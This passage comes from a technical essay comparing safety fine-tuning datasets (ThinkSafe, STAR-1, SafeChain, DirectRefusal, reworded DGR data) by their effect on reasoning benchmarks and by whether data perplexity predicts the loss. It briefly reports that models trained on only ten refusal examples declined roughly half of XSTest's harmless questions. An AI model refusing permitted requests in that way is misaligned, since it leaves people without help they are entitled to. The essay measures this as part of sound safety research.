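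| Response | Base model | Base model, filtered | Teacher | Base model with instruction, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief refusal | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Refusal that explains the harm | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| KL from the base model, in nats | 0 | 1.61 | 1.75 | 1.92 |

In this example, the teacher's responses are closer to the base model than the model's own instructed refusals are. The paper's appendix covers this case and bounds the extra divergence by log(1 + V), where V measures how unevenly the instruction raises the probabilities of different safe responses. Here V is 0.75, so the bound is 0.56 nats, and the actual extra divergence is 0.31 nats.

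The appendix then compares whole datasets. If λ is the share of harmful prompts, ThinkSafe's target is closer than the teacher's when

$$(1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{harmless}}+\lambda\,G_{\text{harmful}}>\lambda H$$

G is the teacher's extra divergence on each kind of prompt, and H is the extra divergence that the instruction causes. ThinkSafe adds no instruction to harmless prompts, so H is zero there. About 45 percent of SafeChain's prompts are harmful. With the figures from the example, ThinkSafe would come out ahead if the teacher's extra divergence exceeded only about 0.14 nats per harmless response. A teacher that writes hundreds of tokens in its own style would almost certainly exceed that, so the harmless data is probably enough to put ThinkSafe ahead even when the refusals aren't.

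The divergence that comes from the decision to refuse has little effect on perplexity. If 1 percent of the base model's responses pass the filter, the unavoidable term is 4.6 nats, which raises perplexity by about 1 percent over a response of 400 tokens. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 also moves the data away from p⁺ while lowering its perplexity, as in the earlier example of sharpened sampling.

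### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem ranks training targets, and a developer wants to know what happens to the model. For harmless prompts, Lee and colleagues give a bound that links the two. On any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, the trained model's average differs from the base model's by at most

$$(1-\alpha)+\sqrt{\delta/2}$$

where α is now the average share of responses to harmless prompts that pass the filter, and δ is the average KL divergence from the training target to the trained model. For Qwen3-1.7B the filter removed 0.93 percent of these responses, so the first term allows a change of about 1 point. The second term is much harder to keep small. If δ is 0.02 nats for a whole response, the bound already allows another 10 points, and once δ reaches 2 it allows any change at all.

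The bound also applies only to prompts like the harmless ones in the training data. SafeChain's prompts are not competition mathematics, and the paper says the analysis doesn't establish that scores carry over to other prompts or that training on a finite dataset makes δ small. This limit is the formal version of the earlier warning that distance to the target does not by itself determine later performance. A model could match its own safe responses closely on SafeChain's prompts and still change on AIME.

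### Perplexity beside the reasoning scores

Lee and colleagues report that ThinkSafe's data had the lowest perplexity at every model size they scored, well below that of STAR-1 and SafeChain. The text gives figures only for Qwen3-1.7B, under which ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35.

Qwen3-1.7B averaged 64.9 percent on four reasoning benchmarks before safety training, 64.4 after ThinkSafe and 65.0 after STAR-1. STAR-1 did not measurably reduce the average, although its perplexity was nearly five times that of the ThinkSafe data. A DeepSeek teacher wrote both STAR-1 and SafeChain, but training on SafeChain lowered the average to 60.9.

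The other models fit the expectation better. The benchmarks are AIME, GPQA, MATH500 and GSM8K, with eight sampled answers per question. The table gives the average before safety training and the change in points after it. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models have no STAR-1 run.

| Base model | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −3.3 | −1.0 |
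| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | −0.9 | −3.9 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | +1.9 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.6 | −0.8 | −3.5 | | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | −0.3 | −2.9 | | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 53.8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1.6 | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 69.2 | −1.5 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 67.7 | −4.7 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −0.1 |

Many of these differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars across training runs. As a rough substitute, we can use a check in which Lee and colleagues repeated ThinkSafe on seven of the models with a different classifier, WildGuard, as the filter. Llama Guard had removed only a few percent of the responses for most models, so the two runs probably shared most of their data, but their reasoning averages still differed by up to 1.3 points. The 0.6-point gap between STAR-1 and ThinkSafe on Qwen3-1.7B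 is well within that range. Most of it comes from AIME, where five more correct answers out of 240 would have closed the difference.

Counting gaps of 1.3 points or less as ties, ThinkSafe beat STAR-1 on five of the seven models that had both and tied on the other two. It beat SafeChain by at least 3 points on seven of nine models and tied on two, so the lower-perplexity dataset never clearly lost. This is decent evidence that a model's own safety data protects its reasoning better than a teacher's. It is weaker evidence that perplexity works as a scale, because every comparison is between self-generated and teacher-generated data, which differ in more than perplexity.

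Qwen3-8B is unusual in that every dataset raised its average, by about 2 to 3 points. The gains came from GPQA and, for the teacher-generated datasets, from GSM8K. SafeChain raised its GSM8K score from 85.3 to 93.0 percent but lowered its AIME score from 74.2 to 70.0. Before fine-tuning, the model already solved about three quarters of AIME problems, so hard arithmetic probably doesn't explain why it failed one in seven grade-school problems on GSM8K. The GSM8K prompt specifies a fixed closing phrase, so the model may have lost points for formatting, and training on the teacher's data may have fixed that.

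The pattern is clearer in the AIME scores alone, because gains on easier benchmarks can offset AIME losses in the average. SafeChain lowered AIME scores for all six Qwen3 models, by 4 to 10 points, whereas ThinkSafe's changes ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 5.8. AIME has only 30 problems, so each result is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all six models.

### Different amounts of training

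Lee and colleagues trained on every dataset with the same LoRA settings, using rank 32 and eight examples per update. They kept the number of examples and epochs from each method's original paper, so the amount of training varied greatly between methods. The table includes SafePath, which trains only on a short safety cue. The numbers of updates are calculated from the other columns, and ThinkSafe's row assumes that every SafeChain prompt went through the pipeline with Qwen3-1.7B.

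| Training data | Examples | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePath | 400 | 4 | 200 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 5 | 625 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 5 | 625 |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 3 | 15,000 |
| ThinkSafe | about 39,000 | 3 | about 14,700 |

STAR-1 has high perplexity, but training on it took 24 times fewer updates than training on SafeChain. The smaller number of updates could explain why Qwen3-1.7B kept its reasoning ability after training on STAR-1 but lost some after training on SafeChain. Perplexity doesn't measure the amount of training, so a developer comparing a small, high-perplexity dataset with a large, low-perplexity one would need both the perplexity and the number of updates.

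The paper's cleanest comparison is between SafeChain and ThinkSafe, because the prompts, epochs and LoRA settings match and the datasets are close in size. But the responses differ in more than their familiarity to the model. ThinkSafe instructs the model to refuse harmful prompts, while SafeChain's teacher responded to them without such an instruction. SafeChain also filtered its prompts more strictly.

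After training on SafeChain, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 39.0 percent of StrongREJECT's requests, up from 4.5 percent before, while ThinkSafe lowered the rate to 0.3 percent. SafeChain therefore damaged Qwen3 without making it safer on that test, so "safety tax" is a poor name for the damage.

Lee and colleagues also averaged three harmful-response rates with the rate of needless refusals on XSTest. Qwen3-1.7B's combined failure rate was 35.3 percent before training, 25.6 percent after STAR-1 and 17.4 percent after ThinkSafe, so ThinkSafe improved safety more, with about the same reasoning performance. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is an exception, because STAR-1 reduced its failure rate to 13.6 percent and ThinkSafe only to 19.1 percent. Part of STAR-1's larger reasoning loss on that model may therefore reflect a larger change in behaviour.

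To control for dataset size, Lee and colleagues also trained SafePath on ThinkSafe's full set of prompts, using Qwen3-8B. SafePath's failure rate fell from 20.7 percent with the original 400 examples to 11.5 percent, still well above ThinkSafe's 4.5 percent. Both methods averaged 78.4 percent on reasoning. SafePath teaches the model to open with "Let's think about safety first", which must be an unusual opening for a model that has never trained on it. Repeating the sentence thousands of times in training hardly affected reasoning, perhaps because a model learns one fixed sentence quickly and then has almost no loss left on it.

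### The same data with different losses

Two of the comparisons hold the data constant and change the training objective. SafeKey trains on STAR-1's 1,000 examples but adds loss terms meant to strengthen the model's recognition of harm early in its reasoning. The perplexity of the data is the same for both methods, yet Qwen3-1.7B averaged 65.0 percent after ordinary training on STAR-1 and 62.7 percent after SafeKey. Qwen3-4B did better with SafeKey, averaging 75.9 percent compared with 74.6 percent after ordinary training. These differences are as large as many of the differences between datasets.

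The other comparison changes ThinkSafe's loss. On harmless prompts, ordinary training raises the probability of the one token the base model sampled. Lee and colleagues replaced this with a KL penalty that compares the base model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary with those of the model in training. On Qwen3-0.6B, this raised the reasoning average from about 44.0 to 45.5 percent and lowered the failure rate from 29.6 to 26.4 percent.

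The penalty could help because it removes the random noise of training on single samples and the sharpening from a temperature of 0.6. However, the 1.5-point improvement is close to the noise estimated above and comes from one small model.

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores the model's fresh responses during training, reached about the same reasoning average as the KL version on Qwen3-0.6B. Its failure rate was higher, at 37.0 percent, and it took over 21 hours, about eight times as long as ThinkSafe. GRPO has no fixed dataset to score before training, so a developer couldn't use perplexity to forecast the damage.

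### Why these results can't settle the question

All the runs above used LoRA, and the damage was mild. The largest loss in the main comparisons was 5.1 points, when Qwen3-0.6B was trained on SafeChain. When Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, it lost 30.9 points, but no model here lost more than 4.7 points after training on that dataset. This agrees with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's findings for LoRA. When losses are this small and runs vary by a point or more, even a good predictor would look weak. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give different results.

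No study appears to have plotted the perplexity of several safety datasets against the capability loss each one causes. The closest result comes from Xie and colleagues, who trained on increasing amounts of the original safety data and found that similarity to the base model and reasoning accuracy fell together. That experiment links reasoning loss to distance from the base model, but it doesn't test whether perplexity predicts the loss, because perplexity hardly changes with sample size.

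A correlation across Lee and colleagues' datasets would also rest on few data points. With four datasets per base model, a score with no predictive value would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them correctly. Pooling the models would help only if datasets were compared within each model, because perplexities from different models are not comparable.

### Two models trained on each other's data

Larger teacher models usually write longer and better reasoning, which a small student may struggle to imitate. To separate this difficulty from the effect of unfamiliar data, Lee and colleagues used two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They had each model generate a safety dataset with the refusal instruction, then trained each on the other's dataset.

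Reasoning scores fell in both directions of the exchange. Qwen3-1.7B's fell more, by what the paper gives as 22.6 percent. Its average dropped to about 42 if that means percentage points, or to about 50 if it means a relative fall. Either drop is far larger than the 3.9 points it lost after training on SafeChain. A second exchange, between Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, also lowered reasoning in both models, although Qwen3-8B's data improved the DeepSeek model's safety by 25.3 percent.

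Perplexity would probably have predicted the direction of the effect, since each model should assign lower perplexity to its own responses than to the other's. It might not have predicted the size of the loss. Lee and colleagues don't report the perplexity of the exchanged data, but there is little reason to expect it to be higher than STAR-1's 7.35 under Qwen3-1.7B. A small model sampling at a temperature of 0.6 tends to write plain, repetitive text, which is often easy to predict. If the exchanged data did score below 7.35, perplexity would have ranked the two datasets in the wrong order, because STAR-1 caused no loss. The much larger number of updates on the exchanged data might explain that reversal.

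The lower quality of the DeepSeek model's answers is the main alternative explanation for Qwen3's decline in reasoning. Before safety training, the DeepSeek model averaged 53.8 percent on reasoning and Qwen3-1.7B averaged 64.9 percent. More than half of the exchanged prompts were harmless requests, so Qwen3 trained mostly on a weaker model's ordinary answers. This could have made its reasoning worse even if those answers were entirely in-distribution for it. But answer quality alone can't explain why the DeepSeek model also got worse after training on the stronger model's answers.

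Lee and colleagues also tried larger teachers from the same family. Qwen3-0.6B lost much more reasoning ability when trained on data from larger Qwen3 models than on its own. The smallest DeepSeek model gained slightly from the 8-billion-parameter model's data, but gained much more from its own. The paper plots these results as the change in reasoning divided by the gain in safety, which makes them hard to interpret. A 2-point reasoning loss with a 4-point safety gain gives −0.5, while the same loss with a 20-point gain gives −0.1, so the second dataset appears five times less harmful to reasoning even though the loss was the same.

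### Refusals without reasoning traces

The result hardest to reconcile with using perplexity as a proxy comes from data that the model wrote itself. Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning traces from the refusals in ThinkSafe's data but kept them in the responses to harmless prompts. Qwen3-4B's reasoning average fell to 57.8 percent, compared with 77.2 percent with all traces kept. That is 16.7 points below its average before safety training, more than three times the largest loss in the main comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average fell from 67.5 to 64.1 percent.

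The trained models lost reasoning and also became less safe. Without the traces, the failure rate was 44.4 percent instead of 29.5 for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 33.7 percent instead of 19.1 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Nobody reports the perplexity of the stripped data, but a rough calculation shows how little it might change. Suppose all of the base model's text averages 0.3 nats per token, a perplexity of 1.35. Each stripped refusal has 60 such tokens, plus one marker that ends the reasoning at once and has a probability of 0.0001 under the model. The marker adds 9.2 nats, which raises the refusal's perplexity to 1.56.

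A dataset of 45 of these refusals and 55 harmless responses of 1,000 tokens each has a pooled perplexity of 1.36. A developer who looked only at that figure would expect the stripped data to be about as harmless as the original. In practice, removing the reasoning would also make the refusals somewhat less predictable, but they supply only about 5 percent of the tokens, so even a large rise in their perplexity would have a limited effect on the pooled figure.

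Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to inconsistent training, in which the model has to think on some prompts and skip thinking on others. A simpler possibility is that the model began to skip its reasoning on benchmark questions too. Comparing the length of its reasoning before and after training would help distinguish the two explanations. DirectRefusal also teaches a model to cut its reasoning short, yet Qwen3-4B lost only 0.2 points after training on it. That training involved far fewer updates, which may be why the model didn't start cutting its reasoning short on benchmark questions.

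A different version of perplexity might detect more of this. *Efficiently Selecting Response Generation Strategy by Self-Aligned Perplexity for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2025) argues that a response's style can give it a low perplexity even when it doesn't follow the model's own way of reasoning. The paper proposes having the model answer some questions first, then placing those answers before the new question as examples, with an instruction to pay attention to them. The candidate response's perplexity is then measured in that context.

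For a stripped refusal, the examples would show long reasoning traces, so the model should assign an even lower probability to an immediate answer. If the examples lowered the marker's probability from 0.0001 to 0.000001, its surprisal would rise from 9.2 to 13.8 nats. But the refusal's perplexity would rise only from 1.56 to 1.68, because the score averages the marker with all the other tokens. Checking the marker separately, as suggested earlier for the first token of a fixed refusal, would detect the problem more directly.

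### Low perplexity with little to learn

Lee and colleagues also tried self-generated data without the refusal instruction. Following SafeChain's procedure, they sampled five responses to each prompt from the Qwen3 models, kept the prompt only if all five passed the filter, and trained on one of them. Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose slightly after this training, from 19.6 to 21.3 percent, whereas ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5 percent.

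The filter explains most of this. If a model answers a prompt safely with probability α, all five responses pass with probability α⁵. A prompt the model handles safely 95 percent of the time has a 77 percent chance of being kept, while one it handles safely half the time has only a 3 percent chance. The prompts that are kept are mostly ones the model already refused or that were harmless.

The responses the model wrote without any instruction should have very low perplexity, since it would readily write them again. A developer who selected safety data by perplexity alone might well prefer them to ThinkSafe's. ThinkSafe's instruction makes its data less typical of the model's normal behaviour on the prompts where that behaviour has to change.

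## Safety data reworded by the model

ThinkSafe has the base model write new safety responses. Xie and colleagues instead have the base model reword the responses in an existing dataset, as Yang and colleagues did with tool-use and mathematics data. Xie and colleagues call their method distribution-grounded refinement (DGR) and use it to test their conjecture that safety data damages reasoning because it comes from a different distribution. Their paper seems to have only one version, a preprint from February 2026. They promise code but don't include any, which makes it hard for outsiders to fill in what the paper leaves out.

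### How the rewording works

DGR processes each example in five steps:

1. Show the base model the example's reasoning trace and ask it to express the reasoning in its own words.
2. Show it the example's answer separately and ask it to express the answer naturally.
3. Reject any rewording that has not finished after 5,000 tokens.
4. Reject any rewording that talks about the task of rewording. A keyword search looks for phrases such as "rephrase", "in other words" and "refusal response".
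5. Put the original text back wherever a rewording failed, then fine-tune the base model on the user's request with the resulting trace and answer.

The paper doesn't report how often step 5 restored the original text, so an unknown share of each "reworded" dataset is not reworded. The keyword search probably also rejects some good traces, because people and models both write "in other words" in ordinary reasoning. Longer traces are more likely to contain a listed phrase.

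The base model never sees the user's request while it rewords. If x is the request, y the original trace or answer and ỹ the reworded one, then

$$\tilde y\sim p(\,\cdot\mid \text{rewording prompt},\,y),\qquad\text{but training uses}\quad -\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)$$

where p is the base model and p_θ the model in training. The reworded text should therefore have low perplexity after the rewording prompt, but it may not have low perplexity after the request alone. ThinkSafe's refusal instruction causes the same problem, though there the model at least sees the request.

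The paper's examples suggest the problem is real. In DirectRefusal, the fixed thought "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question." The base model complied with most harmful requests, so it would rarely open with either sentence. A trace from STAR-1 originally began "Okay, so the user is asking" and included hesitation and a reference to a policy. The reworded trace is a compact summary with the labels "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan", which echo the rewording prompt. Huang and colleagues print a trace from the related model s1.1-32B that begins "Okay, so someone asked", much like the original. Rewording may have made some STAR-1 traces less typical of the model, but nobody measured their perplexity.

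### Reasoning and safety after rewording

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-7B on the original and reworded versions of three datasets, using the same settings. They measured reasoning on GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. The safety column shows the average share of safe responses across three sets of harmful requests, and the last column shows the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails. All figures are percentages.

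| Training data | GPQA | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Reasoning average | Safety average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, reworded | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
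| STAR-1, reworded | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT, original | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, reworded | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

Rewording removed 77 percent of the reasoning loss from DirectRefusal, 58 percent from R1-ACT and 20 percent from STAR-1. After training on the original datasets, the models' reasoning averages were 22 points apart, but after training on the reworded ones they were within 6.4 points of each other. We would expect this if the writer of the responses matters more than the dataset they started from. Even the best reworded dataset still lowered the model's reasoning average by 9.1 points.

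The 3.4-point gain for STAR-1 is too small to trust, because it could easily come from chance. When Xie and colleagues changed "This is" to "Below is" in the prompt for rewording DirectRefusal's answers, the reasoning average fell by 2.2 points, from 48.7 to 46.5. MATH500 fell by 7.4 points and GPQA by 6.1, while MMLU-Pro rose by 6.2.

Weaker safety training doesn't explain the larger gains. Rewording DirectRefusal lowered the safety average by 3.2 points, mostly because the model handled fewer of WildJailbreak's disguised requests safely. But with R1-ACT, the safety scores stayed almost the same while the reasoning average doubled.

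The result also held for the larger s1.1-32B, which Xie and colleagues trained only on DirectRefusal and tested on AIME instead of MMLU-Pro. The reasoning average was 68.4 percent before training, 47.0 after training on the original data and 60.1 after training on the reworded data. The corresponding safety averages were 27.6, 97.0 and 93.9 percent. Training on the original data lowered the GSM8K score from 94.1 to 58.1, about twice the drop on the much harder MATH500. Part of the measured loss may come from refusals or badly formatted answers, as with Mistral's score of zero on GSM8K after mathematics training.

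### The number of safety examples

Xie and colleagues varied the training data for s1.1-7B in two further experiments. When they trained on 100, 300 and 600 original DirectRefusal examples, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent as the number grew. When they kept the total at 600 and raised the share of reworded examples from 0 to 100 percent, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent.

These figures seem to contradict each other. Six hundred original examples gave 16.4 percent in one experiment and 29.0 percent in the other, where none of the examples were reworded. The paper doesn't mention the difference, and its text doesn't name the benchmark behind any of the four figures.

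A harmless explanation is that the figures come from different benchmarks. After training on all 1,000 original examples, the model scored 10.2 percent on MATH500 and 26.6 percent on GSM8K. Scores of 16.4 and 29.0 percent after 600 examples would fit those two benchmarks well. The final figure of 66.4 percent is higher than the base model's average over all four benchmarks, so it almost certainly comes from a single benchmark.

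If both experiments used the same benchmark, the 12.6-point gap would have come from different random subsets or training runs, because it amounts to 63 of MATH500's 500 problems, too many to attribute to the test's limited size. Differences that large could account for the gain for STAR-1, but not for the 37-point rise as the reworded share increases, which is the best evidence in the paper that rewording helps.

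Because the benchmark isn't named, it is also unclear how much the 100 examples lowered the model's score. The drop is about 1 point if 56.6 percent is the four-benchmark average, but about 25 points if it is the MATH500 score.

A model can learn to refuse from far fewer examples than that. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on 10 examples from each dataset and compared the results with training on the full datasets. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered. Before training, it answered 100 percent of them.

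| Dataset | Examples | Safety average | Harmful answers on BeaverTails | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 5.7% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 3.1% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 17.1% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 28.8% | 43.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 40.0% | 81.2% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. That seems right, because ten examples could hardly teach a model what is harmful. But the models trained on ten examples also refused nearly half or more of the harmless questions, which suggests that they had learned to refuse anything that sounds suspicious. The ten R1-ACT examples included none of the full dataset's harmless requests.

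The paper doesn't give reasoning scores for the ten-example models. Those scores would be useful because a developer who could get most of the safety from ten original examples, without weakening the model's reasoning, would have little need for rewording.

### Whether the loss follows distribution shift

Xie and colleagues claim in their abstract that reasoning loss "correlates with the extent of distribution shift". To measure the shift, they compared the base model's answers to the MATH500 problems with each trained model's answers. They scored word overlap with BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, and similarity of meaning with sentence embeddings and BERTScore. Similarity and accuracy both fell as the number of original examples grew. As the reworded share grew, accuracy and most of the similarity scores rose, and embedding similarity recovered to 0.802 when all the data was reworded.

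All four scores describe the model after training, so they measure its drift rather than the training data's distance from the base model. The paper reports neither the perplexity of any dataset nor a correlation coefficient for the relationship it claims.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the similarity scores come from the same mathematics problems on which the model loses accuracy. A model that refuses a problem, or guesses without working through it, produces text unlike the base model's and usually gets the answer wrong, so the same failure lowers both similarity and accuracy. The paper gives some support for this when it attributes the low word overlap to the trained models' habit of repeating safety phrases from their training data. Since the overlap was measured on MATH500 answers, this would mean that some models were refusing mathematics problems.

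Length alone can lower the word-overlap scores. BLEU-4 counts the runs of one to four words that two texts share. In its standard form, it also multiplies the score by a penalty when the new text is shorter than the reference:

$$\text{penalty}=\exp\left(1-\frac{\text{length of reference}}{\text{length of new text}}\right)$$

If the base model writes 2,000 words on a problem and the trained model copies only the first 500, the penalty is e^(1−4), or about 0.05, so the score is near zero even though every word matches. By this measure, a model that reasons more briefly will seem to have drifted far, even if its reasoning hasn't otherwise changed.

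The experiment that increases the reworded share is the better test because it keeps the number of examples fixed. But every dataset in it blends the same two sets of responses, so any property on which they differ, including perplexity, length and variety of wording, will rise or fall together with accuracy. Scoring the blends under s1.1-7B would take a few minutes, but it would still compare only two kinds of data, however many blends were scored.

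### Other explanations for the gains

Varied wording is a serious alternative to familiarity as an explanation for the effect of rewording. The original DirectRefusal repeats the same one-sentence thought a thousand times per epoch, so the model can learn to produce it after any prompt, even a mathematics problem. Rewording replaces that sentence with many different ones, none of which appears often enough for the model to learn to produce it regardless of the prompt.

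Perplexity would miss much of this difference. Suppose the base model gives the fixed thought and a typical reworded one about the same probability, with a negative log-probability of 12 nats each. The fixed thought never varies, so its entropy is zero and its KL divergence from the base model is 12 nats. If the reworded thoughts have an entropy of 7 nats, their divergence is only 5 nats. At equal length, both would have the same perplexity.

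A simple control would be to have a model from another family reword the dataset. This would break up the fixed phrases without matching the base model's style. If reasoning recovered as much as it did with DGR, variety would explain the recovery better than matching style. XSTest results for models trained on the reworded data would also help, but the paper reports them only for the original datasets.

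Longer responses are a less convincing explanation for the gains. In the paper's DirectRefusal example, rewording lengthened the thought only from six words to eight, so the reworded data still taught the model to stop thinking almost at once. If that example is typical, rewording prevented three quarters of the loss without restoring long traces. The printed STAR-1 and R1-ACT rewordings are mostly tidier and more compact than the originals. But the paper gives no average lengths, and these few examples may not be representative.

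The limit on response length makes all these scores harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, and a response that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer counts as wrong. Under this limit, s1.1-32B solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before safety training, whereas Huang and colleagues report 12. Training that makes responses longer would therefore lower the score even if the model reasoned just as well, and training that makes them shorter could raise it. Lee and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens.

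Some of the scores suggest models were failing to give any usable answer. Guessing on MMLU-Pro gets about 10 percent, but the model trained on the original R1-ACT scored 4.3 and the one trained on the reworded STAR-1 scored 7.6. Even s1.1-7B without further fine-tuning scored 28.7, half the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant that the paper includes for reference.

That assistant scored only 19.2 percent on MATH500, whereas Wang and colleagues report 65.2 percent for what appears to be the same model. The test software may have failed to recognise many of its correct answers because they weren't in a reasoning model's format. If so, a safety-trained model that stopped using the format would lose points in the same way. Reporting how many responses were cut off, refused or unreadable would show how much of the drop in score comes from weaker reasoning.

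The LoRA comparison can't settle this because its baseline seems to be broken. QLoRA training on the original DirectRefusal left all three safety scores unchanged. Its GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores also match the base model's to the decimal, even though MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions. Yet the training ran for about 940 updates, while full fine-tuning on only ten examples raised the safety average from 38.3 to 89.3 percent. Either the training had no effect on the model that Xie and colleagues tested, or some of the reported figures are the base model's.

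The QLoRA run on reworded data improved safety, and its reasoning average was 59.2, slightly above the base model's 57.8. Full fine-tuning on the same kind of data had left reasoning at 48.7, so the choice of training method made a difference of about 10 points at the same perplexity. But without a working baseline, we can't tell whether rewording gave any benefit beyond that of LoRA itself. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA alone prevented nearly all the reasoning loss from the original DirectRefusal data, though they used different base models.

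### STAR-1 in different studies

STAR-1 is a useful check because three groups trained on its 1,000 original examples for five epochs and got very different reasoning losses. The table gives one model from each study. Update counts are calculated from batch sizes, which Xie and colleagues don't report for full fine-tuning.

| | Xie and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
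| Base model | s1.1-7B | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Weights trained | All | All | LoRA, rank 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Updates | Not reported | About 40 | 625 |
| Reasoning average before | 57.8% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| Reasoning average after | 40.7% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the contrast. Xie et al. and Lee et al. both used GPQA, MATH500 and GSM8K, on which s1.1-7B lost an average of 16.8 points and Qwen3-1.7B lost 0.4. Xie et al. and Wang et al. both used GPQA, MATH500 and MMLU-Pro, on which s1.1-7B lost 17.8 points and the DeepSeek model lost 1.0.

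The most likely explanation is that Xie and colleagues trained much more aggressively. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which changed only two of the matrices in each attention layer (the layers that relate tokens to one another), and a scaling factor halved the magnitude of the added matrices. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, though, because Wang and colleagues' gentler full fine-tuning also caused little loss. Unfamiliar data may cause a large loss when full fine-tuning is combined with a high learning rate.

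If that is right, STAR-1's perplexity matters only under harsh training. A developer using gentle LoRA training on Qwen3-1.7B could have rejected STAR-1 for its high perplexity without improving the model's scores on the reasoning tests.

A firm conclusion isn't possible because the base models differ. STAR-1's perplexity under s1.1-7B is unknown, and it could be far higher than under the DeepSeek 7B model, which should assign low perplexity to DeepSeek-R1's writing. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) makes a similar argument about 15,000 safety traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote under instructions to refuse. It reports that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept their reasoning ability after training on these traces, and attributes this to keeping the data within the original distribution.

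The base models may also differ in how easily they lose what they have learned. The s1.1 models learned to reason from about 1,000 examples, the same number as in STAR-1, so a second round of training of similar size might undo much of the first. That can't be the only reason for large losses, since Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal.

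Two more runs would separate the effect of the training method from that of the base model. One would train s1.1-7B on STAR-1 with Lee and colleagues' LoRA settings. The other would train all of Qwen3-1.7B's weights on STAR-1 at the higher learning rate. If s1.1-7B kept its reasoning ability and Qwen3-1.7B lost it, the training method would be responsible. If s1.1-7B still lost 17 points under LoRA, the next step would be to measure its perplexity on STAR-1.

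## Measuring how far the model moved after training

STAR-1's perplexity under a given base model doesn't depend on how aggressively a developer trains on it, but the resulting loss of reasoning ability can differ greatly. A predictor that accounts for the training method has to use the trained model. The main candidate is drift, measured as the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model on the new task's prompts.

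### Three divergences that are easy to confuse

For one prompt, let q be the distribution of training responses, p₀ the base model's distribution and p_θ the trained model's. Three divergences between them matter here:

- KL(q‖p₀) compares the training data with the base model. It exists before training, and expected log perplexity equals this divergence plus the source's entropy.
- KL(p₀‖p_θ) averages over the base model's own responses and shows how much less probable training has made them.
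- KL(p_θ‖p₀) averages over the trained model's responses and shows how much more probable training has made them.

Only the first is a property of the data, because the other two also depend on the learning rate, the number of updates and which weights the developer trains.

Suppose a model initially reasons before answering 90 percent of the time and otherwise answers immediately, while 90 percent of the training responses give the answer immediately. We treat this choice as a single token. Each update raises the log-odds of answering immediately by 0.9 minus the model's current probability of doing so, and an epoch has four updates. Divergences are in nats.

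| Training so far | Probability of answering at once | KL(data‖base) | KL(base‖trained) | KL(trained‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0 | 0 |
| One update | 0.20 | 1.76 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One epoch | 0.58 | 1.76 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Five epochs | 0.88 | 1.76 | 1.57 | 1.66 |

The base model's perplexity on this token is 8.03 in every row, but KL(base‖trained) is 44 times as large after five epochs as after one update.

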